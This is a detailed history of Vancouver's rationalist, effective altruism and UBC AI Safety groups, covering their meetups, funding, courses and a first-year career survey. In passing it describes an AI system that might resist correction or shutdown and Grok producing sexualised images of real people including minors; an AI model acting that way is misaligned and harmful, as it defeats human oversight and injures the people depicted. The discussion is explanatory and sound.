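# Effective altruism, rationalist and student AI safety groups in Vancouver

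## What the groups are and how they are documented

Several small groups in Vancouver, British Columbia, bring together people interested in effective altruism, rationality and the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Volunteers run all of them. Since 2011 the groups have held discussion evenings, talks, short courses and socials in cafés, pubs and rooms at the University of British Columbia (UBC). A reading group may draw five people, while a well-advertised launch party may draw fifty.

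Few people in the city work on AI safety for a living. Lucy and Josh, the students who founded UBC AI Safety in 2024, wrote after their first year that Vancouver and Western Canada had no significant AI safety organisation. Their description probably still holds, though that may be changing a little. The organisers of *VAM! Talks*, an August 2026 evening for AI practitioners, introduced one speaker, Krystal Pan, as co-founder of a Vancouver AI Safety Hub, and Oasis of Change's *Vancouver Centre for AI Safety, Sustainability, and Ethics (VCASSE)* sets out plans for a local centre. Neither source gives any sign of staff or a budget.

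### The movements behind the groups

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Instead of starting from a favourite cause, its followers try to compare how much good the same money or working life would do if spent on malaria, farm animals or something else, and choose the option that does the most. In its early years, the movement was best known for favouring cheap health care for very poor people. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile account, recalls that the press once praised effective altruists as "charity nerds" who bought anti-malarial bed nets, and accuses the movement of then swapping global poverty for fear of AI. It also dwells on Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who followed the movement's advice to earn money in order to give it away and was convicted of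 fraud in November 2023. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reported that by November 2026 critics were accusing the movement of cult-like behaviour and alarmism.

The rationalist community consists of people who gather around the discussion site LessWrong and related blogs to improve their reasoning and decisions. Readers in many cities began to meet in person and formed local groups, many of which now use the name of Astral Codex Ten (ACX), Scott Alexander's blog and the successor to his Slate Star Codex. Twice a year Alexander advertises the meetups to all his readers so that newcomers and irregular attendees hear of them. His *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) covers more than 180 cities. ACX meetups are broad social events. The host of Vancouver's spring gathering, in *YVR ACX SPRING MeetUP!* (2026), invited everyone, whether or not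 they read the blog, and quoted Alexander's list of the blog's subjects, which places AI after reasoning, psychiatry, medicine and genetics.

Both communities nonetheless came to worry about advanced AI, for somewhat different reasons. Rationalists had this worry from the beginning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started LessWrong in 2009, had already spent years arguing that machines more intelligent than people could be disastrous. Roughly, the argument is that developers train a system towards an objective but can specify what they want only approximately. Trained systems often find ways to meet an objective that nobody intended. People can notice and correct this in a weak system, but a system much more capable than its operators might be able to prevent the correction. Developers would therefore have to solve the problem before building such a system, since they might not get a second chance.

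Effective altruists mostly came to AI safety by comparing causes. Joseph Kostousov, an economics student who started an AI safety group in Toronto, summarized the reasoning for the University of Toronto's economics newsletter. He said that some experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20%, and that the problem is "kind of neglected". A 10% chance of losing eight billion lives comes to 800 million expected deaths, and even a 0.1% chance comes to 8 million. Many effective altruists also count the people who would otherwise live in later centuries, a view known as longtermism, and this makes the figure far larger.

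The calculation can guide someone's career only if the probability is meaningful and extra effort can lower it. There is no record of past cases to check the probability against. People who accept the probability but doubt that effort can lower it can agree that the danger is enormous and still give to malaria nets. Josh came to the UBC group believing that AI had a double-digit percentage chance of causing extinction within a decade. Most of the students who joined did not share his urgency, and their doubts shaped what the group could do.

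### Present harms, catastrophe and extinction

"AI safety" means work to prevent harm from AI systems, and the groups disagree on how much that work should focus on catastrophe. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause to people who can be identified and counted, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfakes. For example, starting in late December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, built into the social network X, complied with users' requests to "digitally undress" real people, including minors. In a session at UBC titled *Grok's Failures and Regulating AI-Generated Harm*, UBC AI Safety invited students to discuss how the law should respond.

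Catastrophic risks are possible events on a far larger scale. The University of Toronto's *Toronto AI Safety Student Initiative (TAISI) St George* gives two examples of what the student group's members want to work on: preventing people from using highly capable models to make biological weapons, and finding out how to build human values into the goals of an autonomous system. Extinction risk is the extreme case, in which nobody survives. Some concerns, such as autonomous warfare, which worried some of UBC AI Safety's leaders, are hard to classify as either present or future.

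The two kinds of risk call for different evidence and different remedies. A regulator can investigate what Grok did, whereas the case for extinction risk rests on argument, forecasts and laboratory experiments. People also disagree about how much attention each should get. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation that studies the social effects of automated systems, says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects when "superintelligence" dominates the debate while existing models already need governing. People who worry about extinction reply that a problem of that size has to be worked on before it arrives. UBC AI Safety tried to address both, welcoming every concern while emphasising catastrophe. Its founders, Lucy and Josh, came to regret their approach, because members who cared mainly about extinction were consistently outnumbered and most of the others wanted to talk about present-day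 problems. They advise others who want to focus on catastrophe to start small and establish that focus before expanding.

### The Vancouver groups

The oldest group is the rationality meetup, which LessWrong readers started in 2011. Its closest current counterpart is the city's ACX meetup. EA Vancouver, the citywide effective altruism group, developed alongside the rationality meetup over the next two years. EA UBC is the effective altruism student group at the University of British Columbia (UBC). It became inactive in late 2018 and was running again by 2024, although UBC's effective altruists were already holding events with EA Vancouver in 2022.

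UBC AI Safety, founded in 2024, is a student group separate from the university's own AI research. Its founders chose not to register it as an official club, to avoid the paperwork, and then struggled all year to book rooms. Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge a share of their income to effective charities, has a Vancouver chapter. In 2024 the organisation described the chapter as a new group that met once a quarter for talks, fundraisers and socials.

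These groups overlap heavily. Many of the people who built up effective altruism in Vancouver came from the rationality meetup. EA Vancouver and EA UBC share a Discord server, which EA UBC recommends as the best starting point for anyone in the region. The two communities also ran a joint giving season in late 2022. According to *Effective Giving Day Viewing Party, Lunch and Giving Game* (2022), it was to end with a game, based on a Giving What We Can format, in which the organisers handed out money and each player chose a charity to receive it. When Lucy and Josh needed a team, they asked around at UBC's effective altruism club. In September 2025, a regional conference called the *EA Summit* brought effective altruists from across the Pacific Northwest to Vancouver for an evening and a day.

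Adding up the groups' numbers would not give the size of a Vancouver "community", because the same person may have come to an ACX evening, joined the Discord server and taken a course at UBC, and would then be counted three times.

### How a student AI safety group works

Most student AI safety groups follow much the same model, and UBC AI Safety is fairly typical. The core is an introductory course, often called a fellowship, though elsewhere in the field that word means a funded training or research placement. Students apply, and organisers sort them into small fixed groups that meet weekly for part of a term. Participants at many universities do the reading at home, but at UBC groups of six to eight met for two hours over a free dinner, reading in silence for the first hour and discussing the reading in the second.

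The text was the AI Safety Atlas, an introductory textbook available online. Other groups compile readings from several sources or use courses from BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety. Lucy and Josh were unsure which works better. They thought the Atlas was fairly even in difficulty, while a mixed list can put a simple blog post next to a technical paper, so that the same student finds some readings boring and others too hard. But some of their participants asked for more variety because they wanted to hear different perspectives.

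Reading groups require less commitment. UBC's policy group let people drop in, and a volunteer spent two to four hours a week choosing texts and planning the session. For *AI Policy Reading Group 3* (2025), the hosts, Chris Tardy and Amy Au, paired a United Nations report on governing AI with an international scientific report on AI safety, and asked what part scientists should play in policy. In September 2025 the group added a fortnightly series on technical papers. The subjects in UBC AI Safety's *F2025* include mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and AI control, the search for ways to use a model safely even if it cannot be trusted. Anyone could attend the series, though the organisers referred people who were unsure to a list of topics to study beforehand.

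Students who want to do research then need practical skills. Many groups teach these with ARENA, a curriculum of programming exercises in machine learning for AI safety research. UBC's version ran for four hours on each of seven Thursday evenings. Participants worked mostly alone, pairing up when two of them were stuck on the same problem, and a doctoral student answered questions. After that, a local group can do little except help its members apply for research programmes elsewhere. In a city with few employers in the field, continuing usually means leaving or working remotely.

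All of this costs money, mostly for food, and new organisers rarely know how to run a course, so outside organisations provide funding and advice. Before their first term, Lucy and Josh took the Fieldbuilder Support Program, in which the non-profit Kairos pairs new organisers with experienced ones for three weeks or more of online mentoring. Their budget came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In July 2025 Kairos announced that it was taking over that funding and merging it with its mentoring under a new name, the Pathfinder Fellowship, which supports people who run student groups. Each group gets 500 dollars to start, and later funding depends on a budget that the organisers draw up with their mentors.

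Applicants must lead or plan to found a university AI safety group. According to a call for applications by Topaz, they must also know enough to explain the core concerns about AI risk to a beginner. Groups working on policy, security or the welfare of AI systems are eligible. Kairos refers effective altruism clubs, which are ineligible, to the Centre for Effective Altruism, so EA UBC and UBC AI Safety must seek different funders even though they recruit from the same students. Kairos was still taking applicants in 2026, through *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*.

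### Three kinds of evidence

Almost all the information available to outsiders about the Vancouver groups comes from the people who ran them. For the years up to 2019, the main sources are organisers' own histories, written from memory for other organisers. These are valuable because nobody else was paying attention, and they are often frank about failure. But organisers know who stopped organising and why, and much less about people who came twice and never returned. Their explanations of a decline are especially hard to test, since the writer is usually someone who stayed and often wants to revive the meetings.

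UBC AI Safety has published application and attendance numbers, and results from a survey that asked students on its introductory course about their career plans at the first and last sessions. These records are more reliable than memory, but the survey had no comparison group. Students who sign up are already interested, and some would have become more interested over the same few weeks without the course, so a change in their answers cannot be credited to the course alone. The number of respondents also fell from 22 to 16, and if the least convinced had dropped out, the average would have risen without anyone changing their mind. Lucy and Josh acknowledge that their measures are weak and that they never defined goals such as getting students "really excited" well enough to tell whether they had met them.

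Hosts write event listings at the time and for a practical purpose. The listings establish that someone planned a meeting on a certain date and subject, but they are poor evidence of how many people came. The spring 2026 ACX listing shows "16 Going", which is a count of sign-ups. The website changes the word to "Went" after the date has passed, but nothing indicates that a host counted attendance. The policy reading group allows a rough check. The listing for its third session shows eight people, and the hosts, who were ordering food by the sign-up list, asked anyone with a conflict to unregister. The founders recall an average of about five people per session. Attendance may have been higher than usual that week, or three people may have signed up and not come.

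Many meetings have no public listing. The hosts marked that same policy session as a private event. EA UBC plans and announces its events on Discord and tells visitors to look there rather than at its public page, which shows only a handful of past gatherings. The older groups relied on Facebook and private messages. A year-long gap in the public record may therefore mean that a group had stopped meeting, or only that its members did not need to advertise.

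## Organisers' histories of the early groups, 2011 to 2019

### The first rationality meetups

Michael Keenan started Vancouver's LessWrong meetup in the summer of 2011, soon after moving there from the San Francisco Bay Area. He had lived in a shared house that hosted a rationalist meetup in Silicon Valley, and he wanted to find or build something similar. His announcement, *Vancouver, Canada* (2011), invited readers to a downtown café on Sunday 31 July and listed what he had enjoyed in California, including hiking trips, guest speakers, skills training and "impromptu pillow fights". He expected to hold meetups every week.

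According to *Vancouver meetup* (2011), seven people came to the first meeting and talked about Bitcoin, building settlements at sea, drugs that might improve thinking, and whether education teaches people much or mainly signals their ability to employers. For the second meeting, six days later, the organisers booked a room and asked everyone to describe a time when rationality had helped or hurt them.

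Within a year or so the group was meeting every Thursday evening. The host described the usual format in *Meetup : Vancouver!*, an undated post probably from 2012. One or two people brought a talk or a topic and led the discussion for about an hour. The host had recently explained Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, and expected utility, a way of comparing actions by weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Another member had presented case studies of rich people he knew. When nobody had prepared anything, someone summarised one of the Sequences, the long series of essays on which LessWrong was built. Members also committed to a goal each week and the group pressed them to meet it, but going through everyone's goals took so long that they were looking for another method.

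Other listings from the period describe similar evenings. In *Meetup : Vancouver*, the host planned to discuss one essay on buying a house rationally and another on what people mean by "disease". *Vancouver Minicamp Report-Back* (2012) advertised an account of a rationality training camp. These descriptions hardly mention AI, apart from some talk of the Singularity, the idea that machine intelligence might cause sudden and radical change.

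The routine worked badly with a larger group. One autumn, probably in 2013, the organisers began inviting more people, and attendance rose from between four and seven to at least ten. One of them then ran a session on "Politics is the Mind-Killer", a set of LessWrong essays about how political loyalties damage reasoning. The venue was too small, so the group lost an hour moving elsewhere. Several people had not done the reading, and two hours of examples ended in a discussion of heliocentrism and the status of a foetus. Two or three people would talk for ten minutes at a time while the other ten sat bored, some looking at their phones. The organiser thought many would return, but worried that they would eventually lose interest.

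In January 2015 Evan Gaensbauer, by then one of the main organisers, announced two more reading groups in *LessWrong Sequences Reading Groups* (2015) and told participants to read one post a day beforehand. He put one at Simon Fraser University (SFU), east of the city, for people who could rarely get to the usual meetings.

### The 2014 count

Gaensbauer (2014) made the only attempt to count the early group's members, in *Excessive Navel Gazing*, a report he posted to the group's mailing list that October. He marked the members of two online groups who he knew had attended a scheduled meetup in the previous twelve months. The Google Group, which served as the mailing list, had 74 members, of whom 19 had attended. The Facebook group had 56 members, of whom 32 had attended. Thirteen people belonged to both groups.

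The two lists total 130 members, but thirteen people were on both, so there were 117 different people. The 51 recorded attendees also count some people twice. Gaensbauer estimated that about two thirds of the thirteen came at least once every two months, so roughly nine of them, and possibly all thirteen, appear in both attendance figures. That leaves about 38 to 42 different people who came at least once in the year, plus anyone who was on neither list. He thought about 15% of the people on each list lived outside the province or were people nobody in the group had really been in touch with for two years.

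The attendance rates, 26% for the Google Group and 57% for Facebook, are weak evidence of which site was better at bringing people to meetups. People had been joining the Google Group since 2011, and some had moved away. The Facebook group was just over a year old, so most of its members had probably joined while they were active.

All of this depends on Gaensbauer's memory. He was perhaps better placed to remember than anyone else, having coordinated the meetups for sixteen months, but he had no attendance register and counted anyone he had forgotten or never met as absent. He also counted the members he had been in touch with about the meetups, and on Facebook that number was again 32. He seems to have known the Facebook members mainly from seeing them at meetups, so he could easily have missed people who came on evenings when he was away. He asked others to correct him. Andrew McKnight,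 another organiser, corrected some details about a neighbouring group and said the rest seemed about right, but he was also relying on memory.

In a follow-up message, Gaensbauer estimated that a normal meetup had grown from 4 people in 2012 to between 6 and 8 in 2014, and a big one from 8 to between 12 and 16. He estimated that the total number of people attending had grown from 10–15 to 20–40, and the upper figure of 40 roughly agrees with the figure from the two lists. His 2012 numbers are the least reliable because he only became a regular late that year. The first meeting had drawn seven people, so the 75% growth he calculated "since its inception" may be too high.

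Meetups had also fallen from one a week to about two a month. Four people every week and seven people twice a month add up to roughly the same total attendance, so if these estimates are right, the group was reaching more people by 2014 but seeing each of them less often. To remedy this, Gaensbauer told everyone to go to a particular bagel café at three o'clock on any Sunday they liked, whether or not anyone had announced a meetup. He estimated that the chance of finding another rationalist there was already at least one in three, and thought it would rise to about 45% if people followed his advice.

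### Effective altruism and the 2016 high point

Gaensbauer and several other local rationalists came across effective altruism in late 2011. Over the next two years, Joey and Katherine Savoie started the organisation that became Charity Science, and a separate EA meetup began. In 2019, Gaensbauer wrote that from 2013 the people who might have organised rationality meetups were more interested in effective altruism, and that by 2016 almost no rationality meetups were left. Effective altruism gave them projects to join that LessWrong was not producing by itself, including work on risks to humanity's survival.

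The same thing apparently happened elsewhere. *The Craft & The Community*, a critique of the rationality community, says that many of the members most interested in practical results left for effective altruism because its impact was easier to measure and outsiders respected it more, though the essay describes this argument as speculation. In Vancouver, other groups also drew the organisers away. In his 2014 report, Gaensbauer wrote that they had planned fewer meetups over the previous eight months because they had made friends among the city's transhumanists and cryptocurrency enthusiasts, who had a much better venue. He was writing at the time, so this account deserves at least as much weight as his recollection five years later. Effective altruism may have become the main competitor only after 2014.

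Gaensbauer estimated that Vancouver had a few dozen effective altruists by the summer of 2016. They met every week to watch and discuss a documentary or some talks, and they also cooked together, went camping and held long parties at one another's houses. He was writing to persuade effective altruists elsewhere to visit, at a time when a local organisation was hiring, so he had reason to make the city sound lively. But the organisations he listed were real employers and projects, and few cities of Vancouver's size had as many.

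One of them, .impact, ran the movement's online portal, its annual survey and a network that had helped start more than 100 local groups around the world. Charity Science raised money for the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommended, and tested ways to raise more. Its founding staff had also begun Charity Entrepreneurship, a project to identify the new charity most worth starting. In two months they had reviewed 30 possible programmes and kept eight for further study. Students for High-Impact Charity, which was about a month old, was preparing a course for secondary schools. Its two founders had met while working at Charity Science, and Gaensbauer used them as an example of what could come of visiting.

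These organisations worked on poverty, fundraising and building up the movement. For AI safety, Vancouver had only a plan for some workshops.

### Did the MIRIx workshops take place?

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. Its MIRIx programme paid the expenses of people who organised their own workshops on its research problems. A workshop could be an event lasting several days or a few friends reading papers together over snacks. MIRI hoped to get more people thinking about AI safety and to find researchers it might hire.

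The rationality group first tried to hold a MIRIx workshop in 2014. In September, Evan Gaensbauer proposed an October date in *MIRIxVancouver workshop* (2014), and about half a dozen people replied with interest. Some were unsure that they could follow the mathematics, and one wanted to discuss "those papers I fake having read". Visitors from Seattle explained that participants in their own workshop had spent most of a weekend on tutorials and exercises in mathematical logic before opening a MIRI paper. McKnight offered to host the Vancouver workshop on the last weekend of October. But in late November he announced something "a bit smaller than a MIRIx", a single afternoon for about ten people on corrigibility, the problem of designing an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nobody in the discussion reported afterwards that either event had happened. On 1 January 2015, Gaensbauer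 wrote that he could still "throw together" the workshop.

In 2016 he announced that MIRI had approved a series of workshops in Vancouver. MIRI's list of groups includes MIRIxVancouver, with Gaensbauer as the contact, but no dates or events for any city. MIRI had ended the programme by 2024. According to a later description of the rationality group, its members were still hoping to launch a workshop. That description must date from at least several months after the approval, because it uses the name Rethink Charity, which .impact adopted only after 2016. The approved series most likely never began, but the afternoon on corrigibility may well have gone ahead, since it needed only a living room and a few willing people.

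### The revival of the rationality meetups

After 2016 Gaensbauer and several others set out to revive the rationality meetups. The best evidence of their progress is *Update from Vancouver*, in which an organiser reported six meetups in one January, as many as the city had ever had in a month. One was a reading and discussion group on AI and global coordination. Others covered spirituality, rationality and contrarian opinions.

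The post shows no year, but the January in question was probably in 2018. The post's author credits *The Craft & The Community*, published "a few months ago", with inspiring the revival. That essay mentions an agreement that advocates of floating cities signed with French Polynesia in January 2017, so the year was almost certainly 2018 or 2019. 2018 fits better because Gaensbauer wrote in 2019 that rationality meetups had become much less frequent and varied than before.

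The organiser had been studying Seattle, where the rationalists and effective altruists organised everything together and held the same two meetings every week, a structured reading group and a looser EA meetup. Seattle's success seemed to come from this consistency. Vancouver's members had more scattered interests, and the organiser thought they would get bored with a weekly routine. The organiser therefore planned to hold each kind of meetup once a month, with about two meetups a week in total. Ideas for February included a biosecurity reading group, a game night and a "bureaucracy day".

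The organiser doubted that the group could manage two meetups a week in February. That would have meant eight or nine a month, well above January's record, and each kind of meetup needed someone to prepare it. According to Gaensbauer, the revival lasted a couple of years before it ran into the same difficulties as the EA group.

### Why the groups had shrunk by 2019

In 2019, Gaensbauer announced that he and two others were restarting the EA meetups. He said there had been none for several months and very few in the past year.

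The first was that the organisations no longer needed to be in Vancouver. Charity Science had moved on to new projects, including a public health programme in India, and Charity Entrepreneurship was about to run its training in London. Rethink Charity's teams worked remotely. Students for High-Impact Charity needed a local team to teach in Vancouver's schools, but it was suspending that work. Gaensbauer says that fewer effective altruists moved to the city as a result. This is plausible, since he had used local jobs to attract people in 2016, but he gives no figures for arrivals. Several staff of both Charity Science and Rethink Charity still lived in Vancouver, so remote work explains the shortage of newcomers better than why existing members stopped coming.

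Organisers had also left. People who did well in the local group often found work in the movement elsewhere. Max Carpendale, who had organised most of the EA meetups for some years, had moved away a few months earlier. His departure is consistent with the complete halt that followed, but it cannot explain the whole decline, because few people came to the meetups that Gaensbauer and others hosted during the previous year.

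Distance made attendance harder. Some members lived near UBC at the western edge of the city, some downtown, and others in shared houses in the next city to the east. Most had no car, and wherever the group met, some had to travel for nearly an hour or more each way. In 2014 Gaensbauer was already asking for meeting places downtown, at SFU and on the East Side. But the journeys were just as long in 2016, when the group was thriving. Distance probably mattered more as numbers fell, because an hour on the bus is less appealing when only three people will be there.

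The collapse of EA UBC is the best documented part of the account. In May 2018 all of the club's student leaders were either about to graduate or facing an unusually heavy year of courses. The club was small and nobody had come forward to replace them, so over the summer they asked Gaensbauer for help. He tried to organise events in September and October, but the student society's rules allowed only registered students to act officially for a club, so he could not book rooms or use the money available to student clubs. No student member had time to do this for him or even to meet him about it, and nothing more happened after October. He did not know of any student who was renewing the club's registration for 2019.

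Gaensbauer took part in these events and described them within about a year, and his account is specific enough to believe. The club needed a student willing to fill in forms, and an outsider with time and experience could not fill that role. The account also shows how vulnerable a student club is when all its leaders leave in the same year, a problem UBC AI Safety would face when its own founders handed over. Gaensbauer expected effective altruism to disappear from the campus, but EA UBC was running again by 2024.

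He thought that falling interest and falling effort had reinforced each other in the citywide group, because low attendance discouraged organisers and fewer meetups gave people less reason to stay involved. That seems right, but without attendance records nobody can say which began first.

Gaensbauer also blamed the organisers, himself included, for never trying as hard or as creatively as they could have. They had stopped posting events on the group's Meetup page and had never set up the free website that the movement offered to local groups. The organisations and the UBC club had brought in new people for years, and the organisers had come to take this for granted. His admission somewhat weakens his other explanations, since better publicity might have attracted people to replace some of those who left. The new organisers planned to meet every Thursday, or at least every other week, and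 to advertise on Facebook and Meetup. Gaensbauer doubted that the group would grow again unless someone deliberately worked at it.

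## UBC AI Safety's first-year figures and career survey

### Founding, goals and money

In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh trace the group to the Global Challenges Project, a three-day workshop they attended in the San Francisco Bay Area in May 2024. There they met students who ran AI safety groups at other universities and came away thinking they could do the same. UBC had a strong computer science department but no visible AI safety community, and the two had one year left before graduating.

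Before term began, UBC AI Safety's organizers wrote down four goals. They hoped to get one to three students really excited about AI safety, to prompt good conversations about it every week, and to be visible enough on campus that interested people could find them. The fourth goal was that within two years, at least four people should be working on AI safety because the group existed, and at least fifteen should be taking the idea more seriously.

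By the end of the academic year, about 50 people had taken part in UBC AI Safety's programmes, more than 150 had joined its Slack workspace, and its leadership had grown from 4 to 12 people. The launch party drew over 50 people, three of whom offered to help. The October social, an evening of guided introductions and discussion by topic, had 60 sign-ups. Fewer people probably came, since the founders recall between 30 and "50+" at each of their three socials.

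Lucy and Josh attributed the turnout to the growing popularity of chatbots, the size of the university, and a socially liberal student body that cared about bias and fairness. Size may matter most. UBC has more than 60,000 students, of whom fewer than one in a thousand took part. At the same rate, a university a tenth the size would have had about five participants. Notices in departmental newsletters took the organisers only a few emails and worked far better than any other publicity. Tables at two clubs' fairs collected about 100 names but took a long time and often missed the most promising people.

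The money came from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its programme for student groups working on global catastrophic risks paid for food, rooms and publicity, and Open Philanthropy said groups commonly asked for 2,000 to 10,000 dollars a year. Lucy and Josh do not give their total, but most of it went on food, at 10 to 13 Canadian dollars a meal. If everyone they accepted had come to every session of the introductory course and the ARENA programme, the dinners would have cost roughly 4,000 to 6,000 Canadian dollars over the year. Most UBC clubs have very little money and do not feed their members, so the dinners also gave the group an advantage in recruiting.

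The founders' successors had to apply for funding to Kairos, which took over from Open Philanthropy in 2025. In announcing the handover, Open Philanthropy said it still thought student organisers were doing extremely valuable work but needed more active support than it had given them. Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* promised funding at similar levels. Groups that were not legal entities would spend the money through a capped payment card instead of receiving it in an organiser's bank account.

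### The programmes

The technical introduction, which offered free dinner and had participants do the reading during the sessions, was the largest programme. In the autumn, 58 people applied. The organisers accepted 32 and sorted them into four groups by timetable and technical background. After Christmas, 26 people applied, enough for two groups. A drop of that size seems to be normal. At the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, a larger and more established student group in Atlanta, applications for the technical course fell from 150 in autumn 2025 to 88 the following spring, and those for the policy course fell from 94 to 27.

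Lucy and Josh thought their retention was strong compared with other groups, and suspected that the dinners were the reason. Sixteen of the 32 participants answered the career survey after the seventh and last session, which suggests that at least half were still coming. Georgia Tech's technical groups also ended the year at about half their starting size. UBC probably did at least as well, since some people may have come to the last session without answering the survey. Even so, only one autumn participant wanted to lead a group in the second term.

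The group had nobody to lead a full policy course, so it ran a weekly drop-in reading group. Participants discussed the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill, the European Union's AI Act, Canada's proposed AI and Data Act, competition law and Chinese policy. Each session took two to four hours to prepare and drew about five people, which works out to about 25 to 50 minutes of volunteer time per participant. The founders recommend a programme that asks for more commitment. The group also held 90-minute round-table discussions on subjects that participants proposed. These drew six to nine people, whose views differed so much that they struggled to stay on one subject. The founders were lukewarm about this format too, and Lucy and Josh would hold socials instead.

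In the second term they added a programme based on ARENA, a curriculum of programming exercises, and accepted 15 of 26 applicants. Other groups had warned them that many participants would drop out, but few did. The facilitator, a doctoral student named Justice, credited luck and food. He also let people arrive late or leave early. The participants got only halfway through the first chapter (chapter 0) in seven four-hour evenings. He believed that groups elsewhere typically reached the middle of the next chapter, but they met for eight hours a week. His students arrived tired from a day of lectures, and he would have preferred a full Saturday or Sunday.

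Other organisers are divided on whether a student group should attempt this. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a 2024 summary of opinions from 13 groups, includes a poll of about 15 organisers at a workshop, some of whom cast half votes. They voted 5 to 3.5 against the claim that such programmes demand too much of students to be worth running, and 6 to 2 in favour of a few long sessions over short weekly ones. Georgia Tech's group has since dropped its version. Only two of the roughly 40 participants still work with the group. Its organisers had offered help only on request, and they concluded that a demanding curriculum needs close contact. Justice attended every week at UBC, which may explain why attendance held up better there. But getting students to attend is easier than preparing them to do research, and half a chapter leaves them far from ready.

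### The career survey

After the first and last sessions of the autumn course, the organisers asked participants to rate anonymously, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the statement "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI." The mean was 3.41 among the 22 people who answered the first time and 3.69 among the 16 who answered the second time. The median was 3.5 both times. These are the only figures because Josh forgot to repeat the survey in the second term.

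The dropouts alone could explain a rise of 0.28. Ratings are whole numbers, so the means imply a total of 75 points at the start and 59 at the end. If the 16 people who answered at the end had all given the same ratings at the start, the six who left would have contributed the other 16 points, an average of about 2.7 each, and their leaving would account for the whole rise.

The medians fit this explanation only if a particular mix of people left. With an even number of answers, a median of 3.5 means that exactly half the respondents chose 4 or 5. Eleven people therefore agreed with the sentence at the start and eight at the end, so three of the six leavers must have agreed with it. Those three would account for at least 12 of the 16 points, leaving at most 4 for the other three leavers, at least two of whom must have strongly disagreed. This mix is possible but odd. If six lukewarm people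 had left, the median would have risen to 4.

Probably some people left and some of those who stayed became a little firmer in their views. Chance could also explain much of the difference. If individual answers typically lie about one point from the average, two random samples of this size would often differ by 0.3 with no underlying change. Dropout could also have hidden a real effect, if keen students left because they found the readings too easy. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can match a person's first rating with their last. The 16 may not all have been among the original 22, because the organisers had accepted 32 people.

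The most informative result may be that the share of respondents who agreed was 50% in both surveys. Josh had hoped for a "multiplier effect", reasoning that students give so little thought to choosing a career that strong arguments about AI risk would redirect many of them. If so, many of the undecided or unwilling half should have moved to 4 or 5 within seven weeks, clearly raising the share who agreed. Josh, who led one of the groups, also did not get the impression that people were changing their plans. However, the first survey came after a two-hour session, so the comparison would miss anyone whom that session persuaded.

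### From interest to action

When they wrote their retrospective, Lucy and Josh knew of about seven former participants who were working in AI safety. Their goal had been to have four people in the field because of the group, but they claim only that it probably played some part in some of the seven's decisions. The group's influence is hard to separate from what participants would have done anyway. For example, Lucy mentioned forecasts of advanced AI to a man at a dance class who already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience. He came to the group's events and later won places at MATS, a research training programme, and on Anthropic's fellowship for safety researchers. The group may have encouraged him or introduced him to someone useful, but he was a strong candidate before he heard of it.

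The founders' two-year deadline passed in 2026, and neither they nor their successors appear to have published a follow-up. A useful follow-up would include what each of the seven had been planning before joining.

Josh was disappointed by the number, but it does not look low beside Georgia Tech's. In what its organisers called an outlier year, the Georgia Tech group accepted about 170 people onto its courses and placed more than 15 members in paid fellowships or jobs, or roughly one for every eleven people accepted. UBC's figure is about one for every seven participants. The comparison is very rough, because the two groups counted different things and some of the members Georgia Tech placed had joined in earlier years. It does suggest that a group can do well by its peers' standards while most of its members keep their original plans.

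Attempts to get students to do projects went worse. The organisers offered participants in the technical introduction an optional project over reading break, a week without classes. A few expressed interest, but nobody did one. Later they held a one-day sprint, similar to a small hackathon, and two people came. Lucy and Josh blame the lack of mentors and the timing, since the sprint fell in the week before final exams. They suggest making a project compulsory in the course and saying so at the outset.

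Better timing would probably have helped, but Georgia Tech had similar trouble with more experienced organisers. The organisers there supplied project ideas, sorted people into teams and mentored them, but expected only two of six projects to produce something publishable. They also encouraged people who had finished the course to spend a week or two on a problem and then approach an outside mentor, but nobody did. They wonder whether this needs fixing, because anyone who goes on to do research will have to work without prompting.

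Josh offers several explanations for the gap between interest and action, though he says that Lucy and others may see it differently. Paid jobs in AI safety are scarce and competitive, and UBC had no well-known alumni in the field to make them seem attainable. Few UBC professors were interested in the field. Some students needed a secure income or had families who expected a conventional career. He also thinks that most members did not believe in the danger strongly enough to spend months training without pay, and that people often need months or years to absorb the arguments.

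The practical obstacles are real, and worse in Vancouver than in most cities with such groups, but they explain a lack of action better than a lack of intention. Georgia Tech's organisers report that almost everyone in their group who went on to competitive fellowships had shown early interest in AI safety, which suggests that these groups mostly find people who are already inclined to do the work. Josh also assumes that students who understood the case would accept it, but some may have understood it and found it weak. The survey cannot show how many did, because a student who feared extinction but needed a salary and a student who thought the fear overblown could both have answered 2. Asking students how serious they thought the risk was would have helped to tell the two apart.

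The effect on the organisers is easier to see. Lucy spent the second term on a full-time AI safety fellowship in London, and both founders planned to work in the field after graduating. Josh Thorsteinson wrote in *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025) that the most valuable careers to come out of such groups had often been those of the people running them. Lucy and Josh had decided that AI safety mattered before they founded the group, but organising gave them contact with people already in the field, which was hard to get in Vancouver.

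### Present harms or catastrophe

Most members wanted to talk about present harms, so the founders later narrowed the programmes to extreme risks. They were not sure how well members received the change.

The disagreement also affects how to read the survey, because the sentence mentioned only "global catastrophic risks". Someone who joined to work on deepfakes and left the course more determined to do so could honestly have disagreed with it both times. Some of what Josh saw as a failure to persuade people may have resulted from whom the group invited.

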